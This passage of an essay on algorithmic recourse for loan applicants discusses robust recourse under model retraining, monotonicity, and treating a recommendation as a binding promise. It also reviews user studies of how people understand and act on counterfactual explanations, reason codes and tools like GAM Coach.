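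Suppose the invented lender tells its applicant to stay in her job for eighteen more months. She does, but by then the weight on years in the job has dropped from 2 to 1. Her score is now 28 − 15 + 3.5 = 16.5, lower than when she started, and she would need seven years in the job to qualify instead of three and a half. *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes such advice as useless because the applicant puts in effort without reversing the decision and has reason to doubt any further advice.

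Robust recourse tries to prevent this by recommending a change that would still work under any model close to the current one. If w is the current set of weights and x is the applicant's profile, the method looks for a profile x′ that solves

min over x′, max over w′ within distance α of w: loss(x′, w′) + λ × cost(x, x′)

The loss penalises x′ for falling short of approval under the changed weights w′, and λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. The answer depends on how the lender measures distance between models. The table shows the raise the applicant would need to be certain of approval if her debt payments and years in the job stay the same.

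| How the weights may change | Worst case for her | Income needed | Monthly raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10, −15, 2 | 3.10 | 300 |
| By 1 in total | 9, −15, 2 | 3.45 | 650 |
| By 1 each | 9, −16, 1 | 3.78 | 980 |

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, found an efficient way to compute the best advice for linear and logistic models when the total change to the model's weights is limited. The most damaging change always puts the whole allowance on the weight of the feature with the largest value, which is income in the table. With d features, there are only 2d such changes to consider, one up and one down for each weight, so the software solves a simple problem for each and keeps the best answer. An earlier method by Kayastha and others computes the best advice when every weight can change at once.

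Kyaw and colleagues state their theorem for a wider family of distances, but their argument appears to work only for total change. With ordinary straight-line distance, for instance, the worst change is usually spread over several weights. If a profile has the values 3 and 4 and the allowance is 1, lowering the second weight by 1 reduces the score by 4 points, while lowering the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 reduces it by 5.

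On German credit data, with a small allowance for change, the combined penalty for shortfall and effort averaged 0.68 for the new method and 0.83 for ROAR, an older method that isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. The method for changes to every weight at once scored 0.80, but it would be expected to have a higher penalty than the new method because it protects people against more possible changes.

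These guarantees don't extend to complex models. Both optimal methods first replace a nonlinear model with a linear approximation near the applicant, as ROAR does. Nguyen and colleagues point out that advice that is robust for the approximation may not be robust for the real model. They instead sample profiles near the boundary, get the model's decision on each, and look for a nearby profile around which approved samples would still outweigh refused ones if the samples shifted.

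### Does monotonicity help?

Barocas and colleagues rightly treat stability and monotonicity as separate assumptions, because a model can remain monotonic through every retraining while its weights and threshold change enough to invalidate any earlier advice.

If the old and new models are monotonic in the same directions, a favourable change can't lower the applicant's score under either. After eighteen months she scores 16.5 under the new rule. If she had changed jobs on the last day for the same pay, she would have scored 28 − 15 + 0 = 13. Waiting therefore raised her score by 3.5 points, which is less than the lender had led her to expect.

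Monotonicity also makes a safety margin worth having, such as a raise of 650 instead of 300, because the extra income can't count against the applicant. If the lender retrained the model without constraints, the score might fall at exactly the income she had reached. But no margin is large enough for every case, because the lender could reduce the weight on income to zero and the rule would still be monotonic.

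### Advice as a promise

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that the law could treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the lender has since changed its model. Barocas and colleagues describe this remedy without endorsing it.

A promise to approve applicants who follow the lender's advice would move the risk of a new model from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to retrain and can spread the cost over many loans. Under robust recourse, the applicant still bears the risk and has to do more to protect herself against it. But a promise would oblige the lender to approve people it now has good reason to expect to default, such as workers in an industry that has collapsed since it gave the advice. It would also have to approve people who had gamed the rule, unless the terms excluded them. Lenders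 would probably respond by making their advice more demanding or giving less of it.

A lender that promises to honor its recommendation could limit the cost by setting an expiry date, and would need to say what else must stay the same. Monotonicity makes those terms much easier to write. The lender could promise to approve the applicant if she returns within two years with the recommended profile or one that is at least as good in every feature. The old model would already have approved all of those profiles, so the wider promise requires no further checks. If the model's scores rise and then fall as a feature improves, the lender would have to work out which better-looking profiles to exclude, and explain to the applicant why earning too much could lead to a rejection.

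## Do people understand and use the recourse they are offered?

An applicant who can read the loan rule still has to work out what it means for her. In experiments, seeing a model's rule helped people predict its output only when the rule was very short. When people had to plan a new application, a single recommendation worked no better than a list of reasons. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, and they were advising or imagining someone else. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read explanations than of what refused applicants do next.

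### Predicting what a model will do

To plan a change, an applicant has to predict how the model would score her afterwards. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this skill with apartment prices instead of loans, in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants saw a linear model with either two or eight features, with its weights shown or hidden. The researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price, so only the presentation differed.

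In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for others. The table gives the average error of their guesses.

| Model | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model reduced the error by about a third. With eight features, people who could see the weights did worse than people who couldn't. The researchers hadn't predicted this, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment. They suspect that the participants had too much information. Eight features is not many for a credit model, so a scorecard that passes Lipton's test in theory may still be too long for most applicants to use unaided.

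Even an error of $132,000 is about 11% of the average selling price. Participants could have calculated the prediction from the weights on the screen, so an error this large probably means that many of them guessed by eye. Someone who needs a loan may take more care than a crowd worker earning a flat $2.50. A lender could avoid the problem by publishing a calculator alongside its rule.

The experiments also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although seeing it might have been expected to help them spot the problem. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and the researchers found no difference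 between the two groups.

In the fourth experiment, half of the participants received a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights estimated the apartment's price at $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't see them estimated $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups estimated $1.27 million. A similar warning about unusual applicants might help a loan officer who checks a scorecard's decisions.

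This is a weaker argument against readable models than it seems, because readability helped the people who were deliberately looking for errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the apartments it would overprice. An applicant checking her own refusal may be more like these researchers than like the participants, who were not judging decisions about themselves.

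### Reasons or instructions?

Researchers have designed hundreds of ways to compute counterfactual explanations but have tested few of them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods, only 21% of which had been tested with users. It also reports three experiments in which people used an explanation to plan a new application.

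Crowd workers acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. A course added one star, and the workers could choose up to four courses over three semesters. The students were at risk of eviction, so they needed to be accepted as soon as possible. Workers earned a small bonus for each successful plan, and a larger one if the plan was quicker.

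The employer's model was a logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the skills. One course in the most important skill was therefore worth as much as one course in each of the next two. Participants never saw these numbers. They saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Reason codes:** the three most important skills to improve, in order. These resemble the principal reasons on a US credit notice.
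- **One counterfactual:** a version of the student's record that the employer would have accepted.
- **Feature attributions:** a bar for each skill, with a length proportional to its weight.
- **Two counterfactuals:** two acceptable records, side by side.

Each experiment compared reason codes with one of the alternatives, and all 100 to 102 participants used both. In some tasks, the courses that the explanation pointed to could be completed in two semesters, the fastest possible time. In others, following the explanation took three semesters, although another combination of courses would have taken two. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the alternative first, then the figure for reason codes. The number of semesters is an average over successful plans.

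| Alternative to reason codes | Plans accepted | Semesters, if the advice fitted the timetable | Semesters, if it didn't | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Feature attributions | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

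Showing people one counterfactual didn't make them noticeably more likely to succeed, and it slowed them down when it didn't suit the timetable. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 semesters means that only about one in ten was finished in two, compared with about half with reason codes. Most participants who saw the counterfactual copied it. Those with a ranked list tended to switch to the second skill when courses in the first came too late.

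Participants shown two counterfactuals had the highest success rate, but most still copied one of them, even when both took three semesters. When one of the two could be completed in two semesters, participants usually chose it and averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for those given reason codes. This supports Fokkema and colleagues' suggestion that lenders offer a set of options, as long as at least one suits the applicant.

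About three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative in every experiment, even when it was feature attributions, which didn't significantly improve success and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was awkward. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to what works for them.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed timetables to clash with the advice, so their results show that a single recommendation can lead people away from a better plan, but not how often this would happen. They argue that clashes are common in real life because no model accounts for everything that matters to an applicant, such as childcare that prevents her from working more hours. That seems right, but an applicant already knows about her own childcare and has more reason to look for a way around it than a counsellor who stands to gain a few cents.

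The experiments also didn't test a white-box model from the applicant's side, because no explanation showed the full rule. The bars came closest, showing how much each skill counted relative to the others but not how many points the student needed. People did no better with them than with a ranking. With a published scorecard, participants could have checked any plan before choosing it.

### Letting people set their own limits

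A lender could also let each applicant say what she is able to change. *GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for additive models, including those with pairwise terms. The tool shows a refused applicant five plans that would get her approved. She can then rate how hard each feature is to change, from very easy to impossible, set the range she would accept, and limit how many features a plan may change. The tool then generates five new plans. She can also try different values and see how her score changes. She can save a signed receipt for a plan she likes, which guarantees the loan if she meets the plan's terms, much like the promise that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed.

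The researchers tested the tool on a model with 20 features, trained on Lending Club loans. They recruited 50 crowd workers and analysed the results of the 41 who passed a short quiz. Each participant picked a refused applicant they felt comfortable pretending to be, and used the tool until they found at least one satisfactory plan. This took under nine minutes on average, and a typical participant saw about 15 plans.

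Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that the tool had produced after they set their own limits, and only 8 chose from the original five. They disagreed about which changes were easy. Of the 63 plans they chose, 6 were chosen by people who had marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and 9 by people who had marked it as impossible to change. This is good evidence for the point by Barocas and colleagues that a lender can't work out from its data which changes an applicant would find easiest.

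Participants preferred short plans, averaging about two changes. The loan amount was the most popular feature to change, followed by the credit score and the share of available credit in use. Some liked plans that would benefit them anyway, such as using less of their credit. Without being asked to, 32 of the 41 participants also explored the model by trying other values, and about 60% of the features they tested weren't in the plans on their screen.

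The study had no control group, so it can't show that the tool leads to better plans than a simpler explanation would. Participants had just learned to set limits in a tutorial, and anyone who set none had to explain why, which probably increased the number who set limits. The study measured what people did with the tool and how satisfied they were. Nobody had to carry out a plan, and the loans were hypothetical, which made it much easier to accept a smaller one.

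The model wasn't monotonic, and 7 of the 41 participants reported advice that made no sense to them. One participant received one plan to ask for $13 more and another to ask for $1,613 less. Another participant found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvements. Some people rejected plans for this reason, so odd advice can make applicants distrust the lender even if following it would work.

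Monotonicity constraints couldn't have fixed the second case, because loan purposes have no natural order. They could have removed the advice to borrow $13 more, but only if the developer had constrained loan size. The participants could at least see that something was wrong, and Wang and colleagues suggest that developers use the tool to find such patterns before applicants do.

### Do people try to improve?

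*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) studied participants who were closer to real decision subjects, because the model judged their own applications and they bore the cost, although they were still crowd workers playing a game. Each received the profile of a small business owner and 600 coins, and could apply for up to ten loans. An application cost 50 coins, and approval paid 100. Before applying again, participants could spend 5 coins on an attempt to raise their credit score by one level.

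In the first experiment, each attempt to gain a level had a 44% chance of success. With the fair version of the model, each extra level raised the chance of approval by 7 percentage points, worth 7 coins per application. An attempt was therefore worth about 3 coins on average for each later application, so it paid off for anyone who would apply at least twice more.

The unfair version favoured one group over the other at every credit level. Across three experiments with 368, 713 and 416 people, this had no detectable effect on whether participants tried to improve or kept applying. But people in the disadvantaged group considered the model less fair, especially when improving was hardest for those with low scores. A lender therefore can't assume that applicants who keep trying to meet its rule think it is fair.

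These experiments don't show whether people can find a way to qualify, because participants already knew that a higher credit score would help and the model gave no explanations for its decisions.

Much of the newest research records people's opinions instead of observing what they do. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to an imaginary bank customer. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations for qualities such as plausibility and detail. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied how ordinary people compare ways to get a fictional loan. The career counsellors consistently preferred explanations that often helped them no more than the alternatives, so these studies are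 weak evidence about whether applicants would succeed.

Some recent work does test understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked people about two applicants they hadn't seen before, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used 236 crowd workers to test counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single value. Ranges might suit applicants who can't hit an exact target, but the crowd workers weren't applying for anything either.

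### Is a monotonic model easier to use?

None of the recourse experiments described here compared a monotonic model with a non-monotonic one. The career counsellors dealt only with a monotonic model, and GAM Coach's users only with a non-monotonic one. The two studies differed in so many other ways that comparing their results would be meaningless.

Monotonicity may still explain part of the success of reason codes. Every weight in the internship model was positive, so a counsellor who departed from the list could never hurt a student by adding a course. If the score had fallen after the fourth star in some skill, a counsellor who chose as many courses as possible in that skill might have ruined the application, and the list would not have shown the risk. Repeating the experiment with a non-monotonic model would test this explanation.

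In the apartment experiments, the eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because bedrooms and bathrooms already counted separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. They didn't test a version without the negative weight, so it is unclear how much the weight contributed to the poor performance with eight features.

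The most direct comparison involves medical experts, not decision subjects. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle were already interested in making the patterns software finds in medical records comprehensible in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (1997). In later work, they showed experts rules learned with and without monotonicity constraints. The experts were, on average, more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate. This doesn't show that they understood those rules better, since they may simply have liked rules that agreed with what they already believed. An applicant also has beliefs about what should count in her favour, and she needs the rule to match them because she will act on them before she applies again.
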